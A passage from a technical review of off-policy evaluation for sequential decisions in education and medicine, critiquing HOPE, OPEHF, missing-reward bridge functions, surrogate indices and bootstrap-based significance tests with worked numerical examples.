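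People with similar hidden states tend to behave similarly, so matching a student with neighbours on behaviour partially matches them on what the record leaves out. But the matching procedure compares the observations at the chosen moments and not the actions taken there. When a tutor picks among three options at random, a neighbour will have received the same option only about one time in three. Suppose a worked solution is worth 0.3 at some moment and the other options nothing. The average over neighbours is then about 0.1 whichever option the student received, so a policy that rightly chooses the worked solution loses most of its estimated advantage. The adjustment therefore blurs differences between actions at the moments that were selected because actions matter there.

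The averaging also depends on how the regression divides the total reward across problems. If the regression moved 0.1 of each student's reward from problem nine to problem four, the totals would stay the same, but the final estimate would change when the nearest match for a moment in problem four comes from a neighbour's problem nine.

### Tests on simulated patients, hospital visits and students

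Gao and colleagues evaluated three policies in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, using 10,000 trajectories of at most five steps, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They treated every observation as critical. HOPE had the lowest average error, while importance sampling, weighted importance sampling and a DICE method failed to pick the best policy. The observations included diabetes status and glucose, which Oberst and Sontag had hidden in their experiment, so this was not a severe test of how well the methods handle hidden state.

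The hospital test started from 221,700 visits but used only 4,410. After removing visits where the clinical rules and the billing codes disagreed about septic shock, the researchers had 3,499 visits with shock and 81,398 without. They then dropped very long stays and patients who arrived in shock, and matched the 2,205 remaining shock visits with 2,205 visits without shock by age, gender, ethnicity and length of stay. Half of the final patients went into shock, compared with about 4% before matching, so the estimated values don't describe the hospital's ordinary patients.

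HOPE ranked five candidate policies better than any rival did, but the rankings were judged against a substitute for the true one because nobody had tried the policies on patients. The substitute ranked a policy higher if patients whose recorded treatment agreed more with it went into shock less often. InferNet's hospital test used the same measure on 2,964 visits with shock and the same number without. A policy of never treating anyone could score well on this measure while being dangerous, because it would agree most closely with the care of patients who needed no treatment, and they rarely go into shock. A high rank correlation here means that HOPE agreed with a second analysis of the same confounded records.

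The tutor provides the strongest evidence, because students actually used the policies. Gao and colleagues learned three policies from the first six semesters using DQN with different learning rates, and ran them in the seventh alongside the random policy, which they call the expert policy. The errors below are averages over the four policies. Regret@1 is a share of the best policy's value here:

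| Method | Average error | Regret@1 | Policy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 6.42 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.22 | 0.46 | 2 |
| FQE | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2 |
| DICE | 0.33 | none (all policies tied) | none |
| Doubly robust | 18.5 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 1.63 | 0.60 | 3 |
| MAGIC | 17.3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| HOPE | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |

Policy 1 had the highest average gain in the classroom, 0.167, which HOPE estimated at 0.176. The regrets imply classroom gains of about 0.09 for policy 2 and 0.07 for policy 3, compared with 0.054 for random teaching. Only policy 1 did significantly better than random teaching (p = 0.04). Gao and colleagues also compare this result with significance tests on the estimates.

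Some of the gap in errors may come from how the methods treat discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gain on the last step is multiplied by 0.39. If the live figures are undiscounted gains, even a perfect estimate of policy 1 from a last-step reward would be 0.065, an error of 0.10. Rebuilt rewards avoid this loss. Discounting can't explain the choice of the wrong policy, because every student had ten problems, so all the values shrink by the same factor.

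The comparison also favoured FQE and DICE because, for each, the researchers reported whichever of several runs came closest to the truth, which an evaluator couldn't do in practice. HOPE still had a lower error than both.

A test with four policies can't settle how reliable HOPE is, because picking one at random would find the best a quarter of the time. The seven other methods in the table didn't fail independently, since all the doubly robust methods made the same choice, and so did both kinds of importance sampling and FQE. The reported rank correlations are also hard to use. HOPE, plain importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator all scored 0.8, but the doubly robust estimator put the third-best of the four policies first, and a method that does that can't score above 0.4.

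HOPE's estimate for the random policy was 0.008. Every importance weight for that policy in the first six semesters is 1, so the estimate is the average rebuilt gain of earlier students. It is consistent with the live figure of 0.054, which has a standard error of 0.06. With live results this noisy, an average error of 0.03 is about the smallest anyone could detect.

### What the ablations add

Gao and colleagues also tested three versions of HOPE, each with one part changed. Sparse-HOPE skips the regression and leaves the outcome on the last step, then averages over neighbours. Soft-HOPE averages over neighbours at every observation, not only at critical ones. Rand-HOPE picks the neighbours at random, and its results are averages over 100 repeats.

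| Version | Average error | Regret@1 | Estimate for policy 1 | Estimate for random teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.03 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Sparse-HOPE | 0.06 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| Soft-HOPE | 0.07 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Rand-HOPE | 0.10 | 0 | 0.140 | −0.023 |
| Live result | | | 0.167 | 0.054 |

All four versions found the best policy, policy 1, including Rand-HOPE, which uses random neighbours. Rand-HOPE also ranked the policies in the hospital data better than every rival. Careful matching seems to have made the size of the estimates more accurate, since random neighbours tripled the error, but it wasn't needed to identify policy 1. The regression wasn't needed either, because Sparse-HOPE made the same choice without it.

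Soft-HOPE's estimates are consistent with the concern about blurred actions. Averaging at every step shrank the estimated advantage of policy 1 over random teaching to 0.017, compared with a live advantage of 0.113. Averaging only at critical observations avoided most of this shrinkage.

The ablations omit the simplest version, which would use the regression's preliminary rewards without neighbours, so they don't show whether the neighbours improve on an ordinary prediction of each student's learning gain.

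### Where HOPE's advantage comes from

HOPE weights whole trajectories, so the division of the outcome among steps doesn't affect its final formula. Let $\hat G_i$ be the discounted sum of person $i$'s rebuilt rewards. If the rebuilt rewards added up exactly to each outcome, HOPE would be identical to weighted importance sampling. In general the two differ by the weighted average of what the reconstruction failed to reproduce:

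$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} - \hat V_{\text{HOPE}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(G_i - \hat G_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Any gain over weighted importance sampling must therefore come from discarding these differences by replacing each person's noisy result with a smoothed prediction. In the four-student log, the regression replaces the scores of A and B with their average, 0.8. A and B have the same weight, so the weighted estimate is still 0.741. Smoothing changes the estimate only when the people it averages over have different weights.

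Predicted outcomes help with real logs, and the benefit can be large. Suppose a policy leaves an effective sample of 12 students and luck moves each learning gain by about 0.2, because a student slept badly or misread a question. Luck alone gives the weighted estimate a standard error of 0.2/√12, or 0.06. The live gains of the four policies differed by at most 0.11, so an error of this size could easily change their estimated order. A prediction based on more than a thousand students is much less affected by this luck.

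But the discarded differences may also contain real effects of the policy. Take the earlier example in which unrecorded mastery from a first worked solution pays off only if students solve the second problem alone. A regression that sees only the problem number and the action has to add up two separate contributions:

| First choice, second choice | True average score | Rebuilt total |
|---|---|---|
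| Worked solution, alone | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Worked solution, worked solution | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Alone, worked solution | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Alone, alone | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Reweighting the totals of the rebuilt rewards estimates the best policy's value at 0.69 however large the log is, and can't distinguish that policy from one that shows worked solutions twice. Rebuilding the rewards brings back the error that whole-trajectory weighting avoids when the state is hidden. The tutor's 142 attributes probably contain much of the history that would remove this error, but a hospital record may contain less.

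Gao and colleagues prove that HOPE is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the average rebuilt return under the target policy as trajectories accumulate. They don't prove that this average equals the average true outcome, and in the example above the two differ. Their upper and lower bounds are similarly weak. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and show that the estimate also lies in that range, as any weighted average of those returns would.

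An evaluator can compute the discarded part directly from the logged outcomes $G_i$ and the reconstructed outcomes $\hat G_i$. Ideally the regression is fitted on other people's records, since a network that has memorised each score leaves no differences to measure. If the effective sample is 81 students and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, their weighted average has a standard error of about 0.03. A weighted average of 0.02 is then probably noise, and HOPE's estimate is reasonable. A weighted average of 0.15 would suggest that the reconstructed rewards miss something about the students whose logged actions resemble the new policy's, and that the recorded outcomes deserve more trust.

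This check can't find confounding, because it compares the rebuilt returns with outcomes from the same log. In the earlier hospital example with unrecorded severity, a regression would predict the biased survival rate of 0.635 for a treated patient. Neighbours chosen from the same log would have the same average, and the differences between outcomes and predictions would average zero. For the hospital visits, Gao and colleagues estimated the clinicians' action probabilities from the records and assumed that the clinical team followed standard protocols.

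## Ratings, missing outcomes and outcomes that come years later

The estimators described so far take the recorded outcome as given. In some logs, the outcome is a person's own rating, which may conflict with the reward the software was designed to maximize. In others, the people who did worst are the least likely to have a recorded outcome. Sometimes the outcome that matters comes years after the last recorded step.

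### When patients and the device disagree

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with an implanted device that sends electrical pulses deep into the brain. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* reports a test with four patients, whose policies adjusted the strength of the pulses every two seconds. Parkinson's disease can increase the power of brain waves in the beta band, so the device's reward subtracted 1 point whenever beta power was above a threshold. It also subtracted up to 0.2 points for the strength of the pulse, to save battery. The patient's outcome came only at the end of a session of ten minutes or more. Half of it was the patient's satisfaction rating, a quarter was speed in a hand-grasp test, and a quarter was the amount of tremor that a wearable sensor detected.

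Each of the four patients tried six policies, for more than 100 minutes per policy. The correlations between the device's total reward and the patient's outcome across the six policies were −0.40, −0.48, −0.60 and −0.28, so policies with a better device reward tended to have worse patient outcomes. The paper attributes the negative signs to the device's reward consisting only of penalties while the patients' outcomes are positive numbers. That can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every total would make them all positive without changing the correlation.

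For all four patients, the policy with the worst patient outcome had the second-highest device reward of the six policies, so even a perfect estimate of that reward would have ranked it second. Without that policy, the correlation becomes positive for three patients (0.24, 0.34 and 0.77) and stays negative for the fourth (−0.53). The worst policy was probably the one that always used the weakest stimulation the clinicians allowed, since the reward penalises stronger stimulation.

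### Dividing a rating over the steps

The simplest way to use the patient's outcome is to treat it as the reward for the last step, divided by $\gamma^{T-1}$ to cancel the discounting. The researchers proved that if the true reward for each step were known, per-decision weighting would have no higher variance than this method under two conditions. First, the average reward at every step must not be negative, which holds for ratings from 1 to 10 but may fail for learning gains, which can be negative. Second, for every step $t$ and later step $k$, the weight $\rho_k$ accumulated by step $k$ must be positively correlated with $r_t\rho_k$. They expect this to hold when the target policy mostly avoids situations with low rewards, but an evaluator may not know beforehand whether it does.

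Since nobody knows the true step rewards, their method, OPEHF, reconstructs them in two stages. The first stage fits a latent model, which compresses a person's history up to step $t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$. The researchers train it so that $z_t$ predicts the current observation, the device's latest reward and the next $z$, and so that the last $z$ predicts the person's outcome. In the second stage, a recurrent network takes the whole trajectory and the final score $G_i$ and returns a reward $\hat r_{i,t}$ for every step. It maximises

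$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[\log p\Big(\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\hat r_{i,t} = G_i\Big) - C\sum_t L_{i,t}\right]$$

The first term makes the step rewards add up to the score, as in the basic regression. The penalty $L_{i,t}$ encourages similar steps to have similar rewards. It uses the logged steps whose $z$ is closest to $z_{i,t}$ and grows as $\hat r_{i,t}$ moves away from $(1-\gamma)G_j$, where $G_j$ is the final score of the person each neighbouring step came from. The constant $C$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any of the usual estimators can then use the reconstructed rewards.

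The target $(1-\gamma)G_j$ is the constant reward whose discounted sum over an infinite trajectory is $G_j$. Over 12 problems with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum is only 72% of $G_j$, so the two terms conflict in short trajectories.

The construction has two other weaknesses. The numbers $z_t$ cover the actions before step $t$ but not the action at step $t$, so the penalty pulls together the rewards of people who were in the same situation but received different actions. HOPE's averaging over neighbours has the same problem, although HOPE replaces the rewards and OPEHF only penalises differences between them. The recurrent network also uses later steps and the final score, so an early reward can depend on later actions, which per-decision weighting doesn't correct for. If the network split each score equally between two decisions, the estimate for the two-step tutoring example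 would approach 0.62 as the log grows, although the target policy's value is 0.68.

The second test used logs from 1,148 students in the North Carolina State probability course, who each worked through 12 problems. The reward was 1 when a student's answer was at least 80% correct and 0 when the software showed the solution. This reward correlated only weakly with the normalised learning gain. Another 140 students used the four target policies the following year. The table compares OPEHF with assigning the score to the last step, and both use per-decision importance sampling. The brain-stimulation figures are averages over the four patients.

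| | Brain stimulation, last step | Brain stimulation, OPEHF | Tutoring, last step | Tutoring, OPEHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Regret@1 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

OPEHF had lower errors and ranked the policies better in both tests, but it was no better at picking the best one. In the brain-stimulation test, picking the wrong policy would have made little difference because clinicians had already screened out poor policies. For one patient, five of the six outcomes were within 5% of each other. In the tutoring test, a rank correlation of 0.8 among four policies means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places. The regret was 0.41, so the swap was probably between the top two.

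An average error of 0.57 would also be very large for a learning gain, which can't exceed 1, although the researchers may have rescaled the outcomes. With about 35 students per policy, the live ranking is uncertain too. OPEHF's benefit also depended on the estimator. With DICE, its error for one of the Parkinson's patients was 0.87, compared with 0.45 when the score was placed on the last step.

### Outcomes that are missing because they were bad

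Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients with the same recorded condition and treatment whether they feel well. Of the 600 who do, 90% answer, but only 30% of the other 400 do. The clinic then has 540 answers of "well" and 120 of "unwell", and calculates that 82% feel well when the true figure is 60%. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing not at random*, because the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Surveying more patients would not correct the estimate, and neither would filling the gaps with the average answer of similar patients.

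Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, correct this bias using what happens next. Suppose every patient has a blood test the following month, and the result is good for 80% of those who had felt well and 30% of those who had not. The evaluator looks for two numbers, one for each test result, whose average is 1 for patients who felt well and 0 for those who did not:

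$$0.8\,b_{\text{good}} + 0.2\,b_{\text{bad}} = 1, \qquad 0.3\,b_{\text{good}} + 0.7\,b_{\text{bad}} = 0$$

The solution is $b_{\text{good}} = 1.4$ and $b_{\text{bad}} = -0.6$. We can estimate the 80% and 30% from the patients who answered, because answering has no effect on the blood test once we know how a patient feels. Of the 340 patients who didn't answer, 132 have a good result and 208 a bad one, which gives 132 × 1.4 − 208 × 0.6 = 60, the number of them who felt well. Adding the 540 patients who answered that they felt well gives the correct figure of 600 out of 1,000.

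This is a bridge function like those for hidden severity, but here it recovers a missing reward instead of a hidden state. In general, for every state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, the values of $b_t$ must average to $r$ over the possible next states $s'$:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a,r)\; b_t(s,a,s') = r$$

The evaluator fits $b_t$ on the steps with a recorded reward, fills in each missing reward with the value of $b_t$, and then runs FQE backwards from the last step as usual. The target policy may also depend on whether the previous reward was missing. For example, a clinician might choose a gentler treatment when the previous result never arrived.

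The method relies on several assumptions:

- The next state is on record even when the reward is missing.
- Whether the reward is on record depends only on the current state, the action and the reward itself. This fails if a nurse phones everyone who reports feeling unwell and the call improves their next blood test.
- Every possible reward has some chance of being recorded. If no unwell patient ever answered, there would be nothing to fit the second equation to.
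- The next state distinguishes the possible rewards. If the blood test were good for 60% of patients who felt well and 50% of the others, the two numbers would be 5 and −5. Ten extra good results among the non-responders, by chance, would then move the estimate by 10 percentage points instead of 2.
- The recorded state is complete, so the method does not also deal with hidden states.

In simulations with eight steps, two actions and up to 2,048 trajectories, the method had the lowest error at every sample size, whether 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards were missing. With a simpler, linear reward, its advantage shrank, and plain imputation did about as well when 80% of the rewards were missing.

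Wei and colleagues also used the records of 13,943 sepsis patients over ten four-hour steps. The reward was the fall in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. These rewards were complete, so the researchers deleted some of them, mostly low ones, and compared each estimate with the one FQE gave on the full data:

| Rewards missing | FQE, all rewards | Bridge method | FQE, recorded rewards only | FQE, gaps filled by regression |
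|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge method was by far the best of the methods that had to work with missing data, but at 80% missingness its estimate was more than twice the reference value. Its reported standard error there was 0.03, so a confidence interval based on it would have been far from the reference value.

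The test was also easier than a real application would be. The recorded state includes the SOFA score, so a missing reward is exactly the current score minus the next one, and the bridge function only had to learn this subtraction. The researchers also deleted the rewards by a formula that satisfies their own assumptions. In a real log, the next state would indicate the missing reward less precisely, and nobody would know why the reward was missing.

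People who drop out are a harder case because they have no next state to use. A student who skips the post-test but finishes the course still has a final grade, which might serve as the next state. For trajectories that break off, Wei and colleagues describe a 2025 method that gives more weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. The analyst has to choose an additional variable that is related to the outcome, and to dropping out only through the outcome.

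Survival studies face a similar problem when follow-up ends before the outcome is known, which is called censoring. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) divides the importance weight by the estimated probability that a patient was still under observation. If half of a group of similar patients moved away before day 90, each one who stayed counts twice. A second version adds a model of the outcome and is doubly robust. Such weighting generally assumes that, among patients with the same record, leaving is unrelated to how long they would have lived. It would overestimate survival if the sickest of these patients left for a hospice elsewhere.

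### Predicting a distant outcome from early ones

The effect of a teaching policy on earnings, or of a treatment on ten-year survival, takes too long to observe before making a decision. Researchers often use a *surrogate* instead, which is an early outcome that should predict the late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates using two datasets. One comes from an experiment and contains the treatment $W$, the early outcomes $S$ and background characteristics $X$, but not the late outcome $Y$. The other contains $S$, $X$ and $Y$ for other people and need not record their treatment. From the second dataset, the evaluator estimates the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and characteristics:

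$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s, X=x]$$

The evaluator then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was random, the effect on the late outcome is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0]$$

In the linear case, this is the sum of the effects on the early outcomes, each multiplied by its regression coefficient. If a smaller class raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each mathematics point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each reading point 0.25, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

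The formula is valid under three conditions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random among people with the same $X$. The surrogacy condition must hold, meaning that the treatment provides no further information about $Y$ once $S$ and $X$ are known. And the relationship between $Y$ and the early outcomes must be the same in both datasets. The evaluator can't test these conditions with the two datasets alone, because nobody in them has both a recorded treatment and a late outcome.

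The surrogacy condition can fail badly enough to reverse the result. Suppose past students' final exam marks average 10 + 0.8 × their quiz mark, and students under the old tutoring policy average 60 on the quiz and 58 on the exam. A new policy gives generous hints on questions that resemble the quiz. The average quiz mark rises to 70, so the index predicts an average exam mark of 66, a gain of 8 points. But these students have practised less on their own and score 12 points below what their quiz marks predict. Their actual exam average is 54, which is 4 points lower than under the old policy.

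Athey and colleagues discuss the same danger of teaching to the test and recommend using several different surrogates. Here, a second quiz on unfamiliar questions might have detected the problem. They also show that if the treatment can shift the late outcome by at most $c$ among people with the same early outcomes, the estimate is off by at most $c$. In this example $c$ would have to be 12, which is more than the predicted gain.

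Reversals like this can happen in real programmes. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024), from Emma Brunskill's research group at Stanford, cites earlier findings that frequent health prompts can raise physical activity for a while but later reduce it, or lead people to leave the programme early.

Hidden differences between people also cause error. If motivated students do better on both the quiz and the exam, part of the 0.8 in the formula reflects motivation. A policy that raises quiz marks without raising motivation will then improve exam marks by less than the index predicts, even if it affects the exam only through the quiz. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding can produce a rise in short-term engagement alongside a fall in long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate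 Index* (2026) applies the proxy approach to this problem.

### A check against nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s, which assigned welfare recipients at random and tracked them for 36 quarters. In Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers held out this result and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments, using an index fitted on 13,725 people from three other sites.

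| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index, percentage points | Effect on employment in those quarters alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 36 (true effect 6.4) | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The last column shows the estimate an evaluator gets by assuming that the early effect lasts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate" and notes that some companies multiply it by a conversion factor. In Riverside the estimate was nearly twice the true effect after six quarters, because the programme pushed people to take any job quickly and its advantage later shrank. The index was accurate from about six quarters on, even though the other sites put more emphasis on training.

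With data from only one quarter, however, the index predicted less than a fifth of the true effect, with a standard error of just 0.3 points. The researchers needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. They therefore propose a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, for use in later evaluations of similar programmes.

### Policies that keep acting after the early data end

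The surrogate index is designed for a treatment that ends before the early outcomes are measured, such as a training course. A tutoring or treatment policy keeps making decisions, and its later decisions also affect the final outcome. In *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of two policies that lead through identical states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, so no amount of early data could distinguish them.

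Their method runs the new policy on a small group for the first $h$ of $H$ steps. Using full-length records from the old policy, the evaluator fits a model $\hat f$ that predicts a person's total reward from their first $h$ steps, and then averages its predictions for the $M$ people in the new group:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat f(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ contains the states and rewards of person $j$'s first $h$ steps but not the actions. The new policy can therefore use actions that don't appear in the old records, such as a new drug, even though importance weights can't be calculated for them. A doubly robust version adds the average prediction error in the old records, weighted by how likely each early trajectory is under the new policy relative to the old one.

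The estimate is correct if people with the same first $h$ steps can expect the same future reward under both policies. This condition is weaker than ordinary surrogacy, which requires the same for all possible policies. If the weaker condition fails, the method still estimates the result of following the new policy for $h$ steps and then switching to the old one. An evaluator could report that value as the answer to a narrower question.

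Nam and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, with 500 simulated patients on each new policy. In the sepsis simulator, estimates made after 2 of 20 steps were off by 0.03 to 0.04, which is accurate enough to distinguish the new policy (true value −0.006) from the old one (−0.178). The paper labels the errors as mean squared errors, but they appear to be absolute errors. In the HIV simulator, three simple forecasting methods all had errors of about 404 after 10 of 200 steps. The new policy's true value was 405, so the errors were about as large as if the methods had predicted a value close to zero.

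If that reading is right, the HIV results are much weaker. The old policy's value was 337, which is 68 below the new policy's, so using it as the estimate would have given an error of 68. The proposed estimators did no better after 10 steps, with errors of 68 to 72. After 20 steps, the lowest error was 51. After 50 steps, assuming that the latest reward would continue gave an error of 32, lower than any of the proposed estimators. This simple forecast worked well because most simulated patients were stable by then.

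In education, researchers have shown that early data can predict late results, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good surrogate. Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, found that two to five hours of logs from learning software help predict students' later results on external tests. Such predictions could help a teacher find students who are likely to fail, but a policy that improves the early logs may not improve the test results. For example, a student who answers more questions correctly because of extra hints has a better log but may not have learned more. To check whether gains in the logs carry over to the tests, an evaluator would need early logs and final test results from past policy changes, and would compare the predicted effect of each change with the real one.

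## Measuring uncertainty and testing the evaluation method itself

An estimate of a policy's value depends on which students or patients are in the log. A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary with a different sample. It doesn't account for confounding or a badly chosen outcome, because those errors would recur in every log collected the same way.

### Resampling whole people

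The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. From a log of $n$ people, the evaluator draws $n$ people at random with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The evaluator computes the estimate on this new log and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 estimates is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

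When resampling to estimate uncertainty, the evaluator has to draw whole trajectories. A student's ten decisions share one hidden state and one final score, so treating the tutor's 13,070 decisions as independent could make the standard error up to about 3.2 (√10) times too small. If a patient has several episodes, they should all be drawn together. For each resample, the evaluator also has to repeat the whole calculation, including estimating the behaviour probabilities, fitting any value model and rebuilding any rewards. Methods that use nearest neighbours need an extra rule for duplicates, because two copies of the same student would be each other's nearest neighbour.

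The bootstrap can reuse only people in the log. For a deterministic policy in the probability tutor, plain importance sampling usually returns exactly 0, in which case every resample also returns 0 and the interval has zero width.

Less extreme policies cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. If a policy chooses its preferred option with probability 0.8, about 38% of its students would receive that option on at least nine of ten problems. Under the old random policy, the chance is 21 in 59,049. About 63% of logs with 1,307 students contain no such sequence, and resampling cannot add one. The interval then leaves out the sequences that more than a third of students would receive under the new policy.

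A histogram of the bootstrap estimates can show when one person has a huge weight. The estimates then fall into separate clumps, because that person is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

### Bounds that hold for any sample size

Some bounds make no assumption about the shape of the data except a limit on how large a single value can be. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and no weight can exceed $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

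$$V^{\pi} \ge \hat V_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a policy that gives its preferred option probability 0.5, the lower bound is useless even though the effective sample size was about 400 students. The largest possible weight is $1.5^{10}$, or 57.7, so with 1,307 students and $\delta = 0.05$ the bound lies 1.95 below the estimate, while the score can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about two million students.

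A second type of bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality, uses the variance observed in the log. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The largest possible weight now matters less, but it still dominates. Capping the weights helps. When outcomes can't be negative, a cap can only lower the estimate on average, so a lower bound computed from capped weights remains valid if the evaluator chose the cap beforehand. Suppose every student scores 0.5. The 95% lower bounds on the policy's value are then typically:

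| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 0.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein, weights capped at 10 | 0.38 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.06 |
| Hoeffding | −1.45 |

The guaranteed bounds are wide because they allow for a rare student with a weight of 57.7 who could have appeared in the log but didn't. The ordinary standard error assumes that the log already represents such students, which is reasonable for a policy this close to the old one but not when the preferred probability is 0.8.

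Single decisions are much easier to evaluate. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) evaluates policies on data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol. The largest weight was 2.375, the highest probability a candidate policy could give an action divided by the lowest probability the trial used. With that limit and 1,307 independent people, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.08. Weights covering ten decisions could reach about 5,700.

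The chosen Drink Less policy kept an effective sample size of 58.9% of the decision points, but many of those points come from the same participants, so there are fewer independent observations than that. The researchers also split the data 50 times, using one part to choose a policy and another to estimate its value, and chose the same policy every time. This is a good check against choosing a policy because estimation errors happened to favor it, but it is weaker than 50 separate confirmations because the splits reuse the same people.

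In their 2024 paper on off-policy selection, Gao and colleagues bound the variance of the estimated difference between a new policy and the old one:

$$\operatorname{Var} \le G_{\max}^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{ESS}} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Here $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of an outcome. For the policy above, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is at most about 0.04, and it falls to zero when the two policies are identical. The paper's formula for estimating ESS within a subgroup uses the students' returns where the importance weights should be, which may be a misprint. An evaluator who followed the formula as printed would get the same effective sample size for every candidate policy, including ones the log barely covers.

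### Why replicates are not extra students

The standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates is already the standard error, so a t-test across the replicates wrongly divides it by the square root of the number of replicates, which the evaluator can increase at will.

Suppose a log gives policy A a value of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.06, and policy B a value of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.08. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.10, so it is 0.6 standard errors from zero and p is 0.55. Nobody should conclude anything from it. The t-test on replicates gives a different answer:

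| Replicates per policy | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 6.0 | below 0.001 |
| 500 | 13.4 | below 0.001 |

Every row covers the same students, so a sound comparison computes both policies' values on each resample, records the difference, and checks whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. Using the same resample for both policies keeps their shared errors from inflating the interval.

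### HOPE's significance table

Gao and colleagues added significance tests to their evaluation of HOPE because researchers in education and medicine are used to reading them. They describe the offline test, which is the procedure in the table above, as a t-test on bootstrap estimates that compares the mean estimates for two policies. Their appendix reports 500 bootstrap repetitions for the sepsis simulator but doesn't give a number for the tutor.

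Eight standard methods produced a result, and all eight declared their chosen policy better than the expert policy (the random one) with p below 0.001. In the classroom, the same comparisons gave p = 0.54 for policy 2 and 0.84 for policy 3. If the tutor test also used 500 replicates per policy, dividing each published t by √500 recovers the number of standard errors that separated the two policies:

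| Method | Policy chosen | Published t | Standard errors apart | Corrected p | Classroom p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, plain and per-decision | 2 | 7.07 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Weighted importance sampling, two versions | 2 | 17.08 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| FQE | 2 | 12.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust | 3 | 4.89 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 3 | 8.34 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
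| MAGIC | 3 | 20.75 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| HOPE | 1 | 11.67 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

On this assumption, none of the methods, including HOPE, found a significant difference. HOPE's result would be significant only if the test had used 35 replicates or fewer.

Gao and colleagues credit HOPE with being the only method, apart from its variants, whose offline test agreed with the classroom test. But a test that gives a significant result almost every time will agree with the classroom test whenever the chosen policy did well there, so the agreement is no evidence for HOPE beyond its choice of policy 1.

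The classroom result for policy 1 is borderline. The study compared each of three learned policies with the expert policy, and correcting for three comparisons raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.12. The reported 0.04 also looks slightly too small, since a two-sided test with t = 2.011 can't give a p-value below 0.044.

The other classroom tests also do not prove that policies 2 and 3 were no better than the expert policy. Policy 2's average gain was about 0.036 higher than the expert policy's, with a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.15. That range includes an advantage as large as the one measured for policy 1.

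### Scoring an evaluation method with four policies

HOPE and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* use the three scores from the DOPE benchmark, with the regret divided by the best policy's value. For $P$ policies with live averages $V_j$ and estimates $\hat V_j$, they are:

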